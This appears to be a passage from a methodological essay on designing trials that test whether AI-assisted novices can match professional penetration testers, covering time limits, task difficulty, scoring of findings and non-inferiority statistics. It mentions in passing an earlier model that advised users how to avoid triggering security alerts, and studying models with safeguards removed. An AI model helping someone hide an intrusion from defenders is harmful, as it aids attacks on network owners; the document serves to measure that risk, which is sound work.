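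The 81% is a share of companies, and a company counts even if few of its testers use AI. The sample is also small, with 26 providers from a specialised part of the trade. More importantly, the most common use was reporting and assessment, which hacking trials usually leave out. Reconnaissance and preparation came next. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests by itself, and only one commercial provider did. So a tester who breaks into a network without an agent is still working normally, at least at these companies.

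CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, which covers the trade more broadly, reports similar results. About 47% of organisations use AI for reporting and 9% use autonomous agents. But 44% use it for vulnerability scanning and enumeration (listing the machines, accounts and services on a network), which most hacking trials do include. A ban on AI would change the way many testers do that part of the work.

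Client confidentiality is another reason unassisted work hasn't disappeared. Pogorelec reports that 92% of respondents think a tester needs the client's explicit approval to submit its information to an external AI service. Some clients will refuse. The trend is towards more AI, though, and CREST now offers companies assurance for "AI-enabled penetration testing" as a separate service.

Whether the professionals should also have AI depends on why they are in the study. If P₀ stands for a level of skill that used to take years to acquire, they should work without it. The worry is that novices can now skip those years, which would be no less serious if every professional had a chatbot. If P₀ stands for what a client gets from a penetration tester today, the professionals should have whatever they normally use.

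Even the historical yardstick will become harder to measure. Professionals who use AI every day may have forgotten commands they once knew by heart, or never learnt them. In that case P₀ would fall from year to year, and novices could reach it without any improvement in the AI. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking professionals how much they use AI at work, giving them time to practise without it, and checking whether the heaviest users do worst.

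A group of professionals with AI would help to interpret a tie between assisted novices and unassisted professionals, because the tie alone does not show how much skill still matters with AI. Suppose both groups average 60 points. If assisted professionals average 62, skill adds almost nothing once people have the AI. If they average 90, experience still adds 30 points, and an organisation with assisted experts remains far more dangerous than one with assisted novices.

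Testing professionals both with and without AI doesn't require twice as many professionals, because each could do half the tasks with AI and half without, in random order. However, those who start with AI may learn tricks from it that they then use without it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the unassisted scores of people who had AI first with those of people who had it second.

### What AI the novices get

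The novices' condition needs just as many rules, because "with AI" means different things depending on the system, its settings and how well people know how to use it.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can select participants by their experience with AI, balance that experience between the groups, or give an introductory lesson. The lesson should teach people how to use the AI, but not how to hack. For example, it can teach them to paste in the full error message and ask what to try next, but if the instructor demonstrates this with a real exploit, the participants are no longer quite novices. The control group should get a lesson of the same length on using search engines, so that AI access remains the only difference between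 the groups.

How much training participants should get depends on whether the study is about present or future use of AI. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who complained that studies conflate the question of how well people use AI today with that of how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. Untrained participants suit the first question. Researchers studying the second should train participants thoroughly, though a day of training is a poor substitute for years of practice.

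The model also has to stay the same. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the "exact same model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the old version. Other updates make models better. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, which no model had done before. If professionals take part in March and novices in June, an update in April changes N₁ but not P₀. Researchers should ask the developer for a version that it promises not to change, and record the version and settings for each session. If that is impossible, they should at least run the novices with and without AI during the same weeks, so that the uplift is an average over the versions in use.

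How a study handles refusals should depend on what it is meant to measure. Aguirre and colleagues report that half the participants with AI in the RAND trial encountered refusals. A study of what novices can do with a commercial product should include them, because real misusers encounter them too. If the study is meant to measure how dangerous the underlying model would be without its safeguards, for example because someone stole it or found a way around them, the developer should supply a version that doesn't refuse. Reporting results from the commercial product as the limit of the model's capability will understate the danger.

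The choice between a chat assistant and an agent probably matters most. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested solved RAND challenges that most people using chatbots had failed, so a trial that allows only chat may now study a way of working that a serious attacker would have abandoned. But if novices get an agent, an expensive trial with people may add little to a cheap test of the agent alone. Researchers could offer the agent and study what the person still has to do, such as installing it, choosing a target and noticing when it has gone wrong. They should then leave the installation to the participants, since doing it for them removes one of the few obstacles left.

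Agents also make the amount of computing an experimental condition. AI companies measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens per task, and on tasks that take 10.5 hours when the limit was ten million. AISI capped its standard tests at 2.5 million tokens, partly because the newest models solved almost everything without a cap. A novice could fall above or below P₀ depending on the token limit, so a report of expert-equivalence should state the limit and what the tokens cost.

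### How the time limit decides the result

Researchers can equalise time by giving everyone the same number of hours, but the number they choose can determine whether the novices match the professionals.

Suppose that half of the professionals would finish a task within 2 hours and half of the assisted novices within 6, and that within each group, anyone still working always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute. Completion times in each group then follow an exponential distribution. If half of a group finishes within h hours, the share that finishes within t hours is 1 − 2^(−t/h).

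| Time limit | Professionals who succeed | Assisted novices who succeed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16% | 6% | 10 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 21% | 29 |
| 5 hours | 82% | 44% | 38 |
| 8 hours | 94% | 60% | 33 |
| 24 hours | nearly 100% | 94% | 6 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded percentages.)

The professionals are three times as fast in every row, yet with a margin of 10 points, the assisted novices fail the test of expert-equivalence at 2, 5 and 8 hours and pass it at 24. They pass with any time limit under about 29 minutes or over about 20 hours, because the gap between the groups is then less than 10 points. The groups look alike when the limit is so short that almost nobody succeeds or so long that almost everybody does. The gap is largest at about 4 hours and 45 minutes.

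*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* compared one AI-assisted novice with people who had entered a hacking competition. The novice took 7 hours to solve a challenge called CorpoFeed, while the expert competitors averaged about 37 minutes and the beginners 3 hours. The AI tool couldn't use a debugger properly, so the novice had to calculate a memory offset by hand. The novice would have failed under a 2-hour limit, but under an 8-hour limit would have got the same score as an expert who was more than ten times as fast.

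Real completion times are not exactly exponential. Most importantly, some people would never finish. If 40% of the assisted novices are missing an idea that neither they nor the AI will come up with, the group's success rate can't rise above 60%. With a long limit, the professionals approach 100%, so the gap settles at 40 points. A long limit therefore separates slow novices from those who can't do the task at all.

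The time limit should match the kind of attack the study examines. Someone who steals data before the security team reacts may have only a few hours. The attacker in the AWS case worked for about five weeks and could spend as long as needed on any one target. For such attacks, a two-hour limit exaggerates the professionals' advantage, because a criminal who takes six hours instead of two has still broken in.

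Whatever the limit, researchers should record when each participant finished, not just whether they did. Meta's trial recorded the time for each phase of the attack. With such data, readers can see what the result would have been under any shorter limit. They can also compare speeds, if the analysis includes the people who ran out of time. In the exponential example with an 8-hour limit, the median time among those who finish is about 1.8 hours for professionals and 3.1 for novices. This makes the professionals look only 1.7 times as fast, when the true figure is 3, because the calculation leaves out the slowest novices. Statisticians have standard methods for incomplete times, developed largely for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end.

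### Preparation, pay and effort

An equal time limit doesn't make preparation time equal. If the organisers announce a week ahead that the target will be a Windows network, professionals can look through old notes, and novices can spend the week taking lessons from a chatbot. Both groups should get the same notice. Whether novices should be able to prepare with AI is harder to decide. A real attacker could use it as a tutor for a month, so a trial that allows only one day with AI mostly measures its value as an assistant and captures little of its value as a teacher. But a novice who has studied for a month is no longer much of a novice, and researchers can't control what people do at home. They should probably keep the main trial short and test long preparation in a separate group.

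Paying for results encourages effort, but it also tempts professionals to use the AI they are meant to avoid. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers should design incentives to encourage compliance and not rely on monitoring alone. For example, a study could pay most of the fee for attending and following the rules, and add the same modest bonus in each group for solving tasks. A bonus for speed is riskier because it may lead a careful tester to skip checks that would have helped later.

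People's expectations can also change their effort, and researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI. A novice with a famous AI system may persist because success seems possible. A professional who hears that the opponents are students with a chatbot may try unusually hard or resent the exercise. Describing the study neutrally reduces these effects. The people who score the work don't need to know which group produced it.

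### How long professionals take

To choose a sensible time limit, researchers need to know how long professionals take. They also use these times to calculate the time horizon, a popular measure of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate, so errors in the human times make the horizon wrong too.

The most ambitious attempt in offensive security comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a set of 291 tasks with time estimates, which ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate. The study used seven existing collections of tasks, ranging from short terminal commands to real software vulnerabilities. On this scale, the best models of early 2026 had time horizons of a little over three hours, which Clark quotes as "roughly half a working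 day of professional offensive security work".

Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered up to $100 an hour for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, or 30 hours or more for people whose skills were a good fit. It promised tasks that matched each person's skills, so the times are those of a suitable specialist and may be much shorter than an average professional's. Hourly pay also gives people no financial reason to hurry. Ten people working 30 hours each would provide 300 hours, or about one hour per task. That isn't enough to time several people on each of the long tasks, so many of the gaps have to be filled with estimates.

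The study grew out of work by Peters, who had no professional to help and relied heavily on AI-assisted guesses for most tasks. In a later plan to extend the work with a colleague, Jack Payne, Peters listed this among the main weaknesses and proposed paying a security expert for better estimates. The study's use of ten professionals is a large improvement, but "calibrated by professionals" is a weaker claim than "timed with professionals", and the difference matters when using the three-hour figure.

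AISI also timed experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. Long tasks are the most expensive to time, and they now matter most because the newest models solve nearly all the short ones.

Hacking competitions are a cheaper source of solve times, since organisers record when each team submits its answer. The usual measure is the first-solve time, or "first blood", which is how long the fastest team took. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses these times, which range from a few minutes to more than 24 hours, to rank the difficulty of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a collection of competition challenges. First-solve times are well suited to ranking, because a task that takes the best team ten hours is almost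 certainly harder than one that takes it ten minutes.

First-solve times are a poor guide to how long a professional needs. A commenter on Peters's work objected that they give the fastest time in a group rather than a typical expert's time. Peters agreed, and thought this might be a significant reason the study's time horizons were so short. Teams can also divide the work, so an hour on the clock may represent several hours of labour.

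Comparing a novice with first blood sets too high a standard, and the standard rises with the number of competitors. If thirty professionals start a task independently, each with the exponential times and 2-hour median used earlier, the median time for first blood is 2 hours ÷ 30, or 4 minutes. An assisted novice who took one hour would be fifteen times slower than first blood but twice as fast as the typical professional. With sixty competitors, the median for first blood would fall to 2 minutes even though nobody had become more skilled. The exponential model exaggerates the effect, because everyone needs a few minutes just to read the task, but the direction of the bias is certain.

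Because of the same bias, an agent that beats first blood has beaten the fastest human rather than an average one, which is stronger evidence of its speed if the timings are comparable. *CAI* (2025) compares an AI agent's times with first-solve times on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, and reports that the agent was faster on 15 challenges. The timings may not be comparable, because a human's time can include breaks and the agent had human help on some of the challenges. The paper also defines its main ratio as the agent's time divided by the human's and counts values above 1 as wins for the agent, which must be the wrong way round.

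Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, borrow a better measure from Hack The Box, the median participant's time from first opening the challenge files to submitting the answer. Their data come from Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day competition with 8,129 registered human teams. The median doesn't depend on one exceptional team, and the clock starts when a participant opens the task rather than when the competition begins. But the clock keeps running while participants sleep or work on something else, and teams that never submit an answer have no completion time.

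The contest was open to anyone, so Petrov and Volkov also had to decide whose times counted as expert. They defined experts by leaderboard position and tried different cutoffs. The estimated time horizon changed with the cutoff but stayed within the same order of magnitude. That may be precise enough for a rough trend in AI capabilities, but it isn't for a claim that novices match professionals, because the two groups in the time-limit example differ only by a factor of three. A study of expert-equivalence has to time its own professionals, on its own tasks, under the same conditions as the novices.

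## Tasks and scoring that can tell novices from professionals

Identical machines and time limits don't help if the tasks are so easy that even unassisted novices match the professionals.

Medical researchers would say that such a study lacks assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to detect differences between treatments if they exist. Poor assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false success in a trial meant to show that two treatments are equally good, but not in a trial meant to show that one is better.

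Even faults that affect both groups equally can shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose professionals truly lead assisted novices by 12 points and the margin is 10. If a fifth of the machines in each group crash and their users score zero, the measured lead shrinks to 9.6 points, and the novices fall within the margin.

Where ethics allow, the European Medicines Agency recommends testing a new drug against both an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected an inferior new drug either. In a hacking study, professionals correspond to the established drug and unassisted novices to the placebo. Researchers should state in advance how far they expect P₀ to exceed N₀, and check this before they interpret the assisted novices' results. At a minimum, P₀ − N₀ must be larger than the margin, or novices without AI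 would count as expert-equivalent. If the professionals don't clearly outscore the unassisted novices, the tasks may be unsuitable or the recruited professionals may not be very skilled. In either case, a tie between professionals and assisted novices can't be interpreted.

### Tasks that everyone solves or nobody does

A task cannot separate novices from professionals if everyone solves it or nobody does. The first case is a ceiling effect, because better participants have no room to score higher, and the second is a floor effect.

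A collection of tasks can contain many that everyone solves and many that no one solves. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), at the time the two governments' AI safety institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. For part of that test, the US institute gave o1 and four other models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges. All five models solved 11 of the challenges at least once, and 22 went unsolved. Only the remaining seven were solved at least once by some models and never by others.

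Tasks that everyone or nobody solves can make AI-assisted novices look equivalent to professionals when they are not. If everyone solves eight of a study's 20 tasks and nobody solves another eight, only the remaining four can show a difference in skill.

| | Unassisted novices | Assisted novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the four tasks that depend on skill | 10% | 35% | 75% |
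| Success on all 20 tasks | 42% | 47% | 55% |

On the four tasks, the assisted novices are 40 points behind the professionals. Over all 20 tasks they are 8 points behind, so they pass if the allowed margin is 10 points. The uplift also shrinks, from 25 points to 5. The share of the gap closed is about 38% in both rows, because the uninformative tasks shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it is worth reporting next to the other two measures.

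Partial credit can make a task useful even when it is too long to finish. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended scoring the parts of a complex task separately, which would have helped with the RAND trial's attack chains that almost nobody completed. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, counting completed steps can separate people who all fail to finish. But the steps aren't equally hard, so someone who completes 16 hasn't necessarily done half the work.

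### Finding unsuitable tasks with a pilot

Researchers can find these tasks by running a pilot before the main study. A few professionals and a few unassisted novices attempt each candidate task under the planned time limit. If no professional solves a task, researchers can extend the limit, divide the task into steps or drop it. If every professional finishes within minutes, the task may be too easy, which researchers can check by looking at the novices' results. A high success rate among professionals is acceptable, because a task separates the two groups perfectly when every professional solves it and no unassisted novice does.

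Small pilots give only a rough estimate of how often professionals can complete a task. If five professionals all fail, the true success rate among professionals could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. After ten failures, the corresponding limit is about 26%. It therefore makes sense to ask the pilot professionals why they failed, because a task they needed another hour to finish requires a different fix from one they had no idea how to start.

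When tasks are selected this way, those on which professionals happened to do well in the pilot will, on average, show a smaller gap in the main study, so researchers should plan for that and recruit new participants. The selected tasks are also no longer a fair sample of what attackers do, because many real targets are easy, as they were in the AWS case. Discarding every easy task gives a better measure of skill but less evidence about how much damage a novice could do. Researchers should report how many tasks they dropped and why.

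### AISI's difficulty scale

A pilot is expensive, and AISI uses a cheaper way to judge difficulty, labelling each task with the experience a person would need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70 that AISI used in 2026.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
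| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The published account of how tasks were labelled comes from the o1 test. According to US AISI and UK AISI, whoever created or adapted a task proposed a rating, and an in-house cybersecurity researcher then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. For 15 public tasks from a hacking competition called CSAW, the reviewers also had information on how competitors did. The other 32 tasks were private. Reviewers rated each task separately for every skill it required, so one task could have several labels. For example, breaking out of a "chroot jail", which confines a program to one part of the file system, was rated apprentice level for exploitation but only non-expert level for network operations.

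AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used the scale to describe two years of progress. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, passed 20% in the last quarter of 2024, and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025. By May 2026, AISI was reporting success rates near 100% for two newer models on the suite's longest tasks, which is a ceiling effect.

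### Whether a label can replace measured professionals

A study needs to test professionals on its tasks before it can report that assisted novices have reached "practitioner level". The label is a prediction about who could solve a task, and it doesn't give the share of practitioners who would solve it within the time limit. Suppose assisted novices solve half of a study's practitioner-level tasks. They have matched real practitioners if those practitioners would solve 45%, but they are far behind if practitioners would solve 90%.

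The heading of a chart in the AISI report makes this mistake. It says that AI models perform cyber tasks "as well as technical non-experts", but the chart shows only the models' success rates, with no measurements of non-experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also defines apprentice level in two ways, as less than one year of experience in its list of milestones and as one to three years in its glossary.

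Even the tasks with competition data weren't tested under matching conditions. US AISI and UK AISI say that competitors may have received more detailed instructions, which UK AISI cut down to its usual minimal prompt. They also warn that a task labelled with a given skill level may not reflect the real work of people at that level.

AI also changes which tasks are hard. In the same tests, o1 failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts, while an Anthropic model solved a practitioner-level task. On Cybench, o1 always solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes but never solved one that had taken 29 minutes. An assisted novice's results will probably be similarly uneven, so success on one practitioner-level task is weak evidence of success on another.

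Labels are still useful for choosing which tasks to pilot. Researchers could give professionals and novices a random sample of the labelled tasks and check how well the labels predict their success. If the labels predict it well, they could support a rough statement about difficulty. But a claim of expert-equivalence requires measuring professionals' performance, because P₀ is half of the comparison. AISI itself considers measured human times a more objective guide to difficulty than the alternatives.

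### Participants and models that have seen the task before

A professional may have solved a public challenge years ago, at a competition or while studying for a certificate, and an AI model may have read a published solution during training. A trial can block websites to stop people looking up answers during the study, but this doesn't prevent earlier exposure.

Professionals who remember a task raise P₀ and make expert-equivalence harder to reach, while a model that has learnt the solution raises N₁ and makes it easier. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. The model's exposure also inflates the uplift, because unassisted novices don't benefit from it.

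Researchers can ask participants after each task whether they recognised it, and analyse the results with and without those who did. They can test the AI by giving it a challenge's name and description, without access to the target, and asking for the solution. A correct flag would be strong evidence of memorisation, but a wrong answer would be weaker evidence against it, since the model could have learnt the method without the flag. A better test is to build a new version of the challenge with the same weakness but different details, and see whether the AI's success rate falls.

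US AISI and UK AISI describe a trade-off between public and private tasks. Public tasks come with data on human competitors, while private tasks are less likely to be in the training data and can imitate a particular kind of misuse. Private tasks are better for a trial with its own professionals, because the pilot supplies the human data. They are expensive, though, and some researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues wanted organisations to share the cost through common task libraries. Such a library would have to stay closed and replace its tasks regularly, because more people would see the answers with each study that used it.

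### What a flag leaves out

A flag is easy to score and hard to dispute, since a participant either has the hidden string or doesn't. But flag scoring misses much of what separates a good tester from a poor one. On a real job, the tester has to find a weakness without being told that one exists, confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. In a typical challenge, the organisers guarantee that there is something to find.

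The omission of stealth matters more for misuse. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a novice who follows an AI's advice to scan everything at full speed can score as well as a professional who works quietly. Assisted novices might not do badly if stealth counted. US AISI and UK AISI report that o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, could warn users that a technique might trigger an alert and advise them how to avoid it. Researchers could test this by running standard detection software on the range and counting the alerts each participant causes.

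Short challenges also leave out chaining, which means using one weakness to reach the next. Someone who can solve five separate steps may not notice that the password found in the second step works in the third. A range tests this as long as the organisers don't give out the missing password when someone gets stuck. If they do, they should record the later steps separately from the unaided chain.

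*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more broadly that measuring a model's capabilities isn't enough to establish the risk it poses, and that an assessment should also cover operational factors and impact. Stealth is an operational factor, and the severity of a finding reflects its impact. A study that scores both comes closer to measuring the risk, though it still can't show whether anyone would carry out the attack.

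### Grading findings and penalising false alarms

To measure the quality of findings, a study can ask participants to submit a short report on each weakness, as Lin and colleagues did with their ten testers. Experienced testers then try to reproduce each finding on a fresh copy of the network and rate its severity on a scale the researchers fixed in advance. Two graders should work independently, so that readers can see how often the graders agree.

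The graders shouldn't know who wrote a report. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that people who know which treatment a patient received may assess the outcome differently. A grader who expects little of novices might dismiss a vague report that they would have accepted from a professional. Removing names isn't enough, because chatbots have a recognisable style. A short form with fixed fields for the affected machine, the weakness, the steps to reproduce it and the evidence would hide most of that style. After grading, researchers can ask the graders to guess each author's group, and treat the blinding as failed if the guesses are much better than chance.

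The fixed form makes it harder to grade the writing, which is part of a professional's job. Researchers who want to measure reporting skill could have other graders score the full reports separately, though those graders will sometimes recognise the AI's prose.

The researchers also have to decide how much to penalize false alarms. Suppose the average professional submits 9 real findings and 1 false alarm, while the average assisted novice submits 11 real findings and 9 false alarms. The novices lead if only real findings count, but the professionals lead 8 to 2 if each real finding earns a point and each false alarm loses one.

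| | Real findings | False alarms | Score without a penalty | Score with one point off per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Assisted novice | 11 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The novices win by 2 points without a penalty but lose by 6 with a penalty of one point. Both groups score 8.75 when the penalty is a quarter of a point, and the professionals lead when it is higher. Researchers who set the penalty after seeing the data can therefore determine which group wins.

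How heavily to penalise false alarms depends on whose work the study is meant to represent. A client pays staff to investigate each one, so the penalty should be heavy in a study of whether assisted novices could replace professional testers. A criminal who follows a false lead mostly loses time. If participants have to exploit each weakness within a time limit, the limit already penalises false leads, and a further penalty would count the lost time twice. If the attack has to stay hidden, however, each failed attempt may also alert the defenders. It is then better to penalise the alerts themselves, since a false lead that nobody notices does the attacker little harm.

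## What it takes to show that novices match professionals

Once researchers have decided how to score the two groups, they have to decide how close the results must be to count as a match, and how many people they need to show it. The usual statistical tests don't help much because they are designed to detect differences, and a small study can easily miss a large difference.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

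Suppose 7 of 10 professionals (70%) break into a test network, and 30 of 75 AI-assisted novices (40%) do. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which means a gap of at least 30 percentage points would occur about 7% of the time if the groups truly had equal success rates. Because 0.07 is above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, the researchers could report "no significant difference". Chance could explain the gap, but so could a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from about 0 to 60 points.

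The smaller the study, the easier it is to find no significant difference between novices and professionals. With three people in each group, even if every professional succeeded and every novice failed, Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for tiny samples, would give p = 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise replication projects that count two non-significant results as a success, and point out that small enough samples can virtually always produce this outcome.

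In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding misread it as showing no effect. The same risk arises when comparing AI-assisted novices with experts. For *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the hearts of 240 patients, and the summary reports "no significant difference" between their exams. A reader can't tell from that phrase alone how large a difference the trial ruled out.

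### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Drug regulators have the same problem when a company wants to show that a new drug works about as well as an old one. Their solution is to reverse the burden of proof. The researchers start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by an important amount, and need evidence to reject it. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out the procedure, which carries over to hacking as follows:

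1. Before the study, the researchers choose the margin m.
2. They take as the null hypothesis that the novices are worse by at least the margin (P₀ − N₁ ≥ m). The alternative is that any shortfall is smaller (P₀ − N₁ < m).
3. After the study, they calculate a confidence interval for P₀ − N₁.
4. If the upper end of the interval is below m, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the novices are non-inferior. Otherwise, they haven't shown it.

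Expert-equivalence is a claim of non-inferiority, because it still holds if the novices do better than the professionals. A strict equivalence test also has to rule out that the novices are better by more than m. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the common method, which is to run a one-sided test in each direction and require both to succeed.

Tomek and colleagues use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error on each side. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency normally expect a 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk on each side. The table uses 90% intervals and a margin of 15 points.

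| Interval for P₀ − N₁, in points | Are the novices non-inferior? | Are the groups equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 13 | Yes, although they are worse | Yes, although they differ |
| −30 to −5 | Yes, and they are better | Not shown |
| −25 to 29 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 18 to 40 | No | No |

If the interval for the professionals' lead runs from 3 to 13 points, the professionals are better, but the novices still pass the non-inferiority test. The FDA gives a similar example and warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely supports calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". Researchers with this result should report that the novices were worse by 3 to 13 points, not that they were as good as the professionals.

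An interval of −25 to 29 shows almost nothing, but people may read it as reassuring. When a drug trial fails to show non-inferiority, doctors can keep prescribing the old drug. An AI developer whose misuse study fails to show that novices match professionals may instead conclude that they don't, and release the model. But the study shows that novices are still well short of professionals only if the whole interval lies above the margin, as an interval of 18 to 40 does.

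### Choosing the margin

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the entire effect of the old drug compared with a placebo, and M2, which is smaller, is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. In a hacking study, M1 corresponds to P₀ − N₀, the upper limit for any margin, and M2 corresponds to the largest shortfall that wouldn't matter for the risk.

For trials of heart drugs, M2 is usually half of M1. For antibiotics, whose effects tend to be large, it is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points. The European Medicines Agency rejects any fraction that comes without an explanation of what losing that much of the effect would mean. If professionals succeed 90% of the time and unassisted novices 10%, the heart-drug rule would allow a shortfall of 40 points. Assisted novices who succeeded 55% of the time would then count as matching professionals, even though they failed more than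 four times as often.

One way to justify a margin is to consider how much a lower success rate would hinder a criminal. Someone who can choose among many similar targets, and succeeds against each with probability p, needs 1/p attempts per success on average. Lowering the success rate from 60% to 45% raises that average from 1.7 attempts to 2.2. The extra attempts take some time but hardly change who could commit the crime. The same 15-point drop matters far more when success is rare. Going from 20% to 5% raises the average from 5 attempts to 20.

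A 15-point margin is therefore defensible when professionals succeed about 60% of the time but absurd when they succeed 20% of the time. If researchers can't predict P₀, they could set the margin as a ratio, such as requiring novices to succeed at least three-quarters as often as professionals. That allows a shortfall of 15 points at 60% but only 5 points at 20%. Either margin should be narrower for an attacker who gets a single chance at a well-defended target, because that person can't make up for a failure by trying elsewhere.

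Researchers could also base the margin on the ordinary variation among professionals. If clients pay for junior testers who score 10 points below the average, novices within 10 points of the average perform at least as well as some working professionals. But this only works if the professionals were strictly screened. Variation as wide as that among the ten testers in Lin and colleagues' study could justify almost any margin.

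Experts can help researchers choose between these arguments. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested consulting domain experts and decision-makers before a study begins and registering what they expect the results to mean in the real world. Those running the study could also ask them how large a shortfall would change their decision about releasing a model.

Researchers shouldn't choose a margin to fit the number of professionals they can afford. The European Medicines Agency calls this bad practice, and says that if no feasible trial could rule out a relevant difference, the researchers should admit it. The temptation is strong in this field because the samples needed are large.

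### How many people a trial needs

Suppose each participant either succeeds or fails, and the two groups are the same size. A standard formula, one of those built into the sample-size program that Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023) describe in *artbin*, gives the number of people needed in each group:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [P₀(1 − P₀) + N₁(1 − N₁)] ÷ [m − (P₀ − N₁)]²**

P₀ and N₁ are the success rates the researchers expect, and m is the margin, all as fractions. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, and is 1.645 for a one-sided risk of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability that the study will show non-inferiority if the expected rates are right. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

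If both groups succeed 60% of the time and the margin is 15 points, the term in square brackets in the numerator is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and the denominator is 0.15² = 0.0225. Since (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18, n = 6.18 × 0.48 ÷ 0.0225, or about 132 people per group. Small changes to the assumptions change the required sample size a lot.

| Change from the example | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 132 |
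| One-sided risk of 2.5%, as drug regulators expect | 168 |
| Equivalence in both directions | 183 |
| Margin of 10 points | 297 |
| Margin of 5 points | 1,188 |
| Assisted novices really succeed 55% of the time | 302 |
| Assisted novices really succeed 65% of the time | 73 |

The last row shows how optimistic assumptions can lower the number of participants a study appears to need. Marley-Zagar and colleagues use the example of a real trial of a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Its planners expected the new treatment to succeed 75% of the time and the old one 70%, so they calculated that they needed 399 patients. If they had expected the treatments to be equally good, the same formula would have given about 930. A hacking study planned on the assumption that novices will beat professionals will be too small if the two groups tie.

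Showing that assisted novices are still far behind professionals takes about as many people as showing that they match them. If professionals succeed 60% of the time and assisted novices 30%, a study needs 124 people per group to have 80% power to show that the gap is more than 15 points.

Professionals are scarce, so it makes sense to recruit more novices than professionals. With k assisted novices per professional and the original assumptions, the study needs 66 × (1 + 1/k) professionals. The costs below exclude the control group and assume $2,000 per professional, the amount Lin and colleagues paid, and $200 per novice, which is a guess.

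| Novices per professional | Professionals | Assisted novices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 132 | $290,400 |
| 3 | 88 | 264 | $228,800 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | $240,000 |
| 10 | 73 | 730 | $292,000 |
| Unlimited | 66 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The cheapest design uses about three novices per professional, which is roughly the square root of the ratio of a professional's cost to a novice's. Adding more novices beyond that barely reduces the number of professionals needed, and the study needs at least 66 professionals however many novices it includes.

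Most studies are much smaller than this. Across all fields, the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, counting all groups. The Tularosa study's 132 professional red teamers would have been just enough for equal groups.

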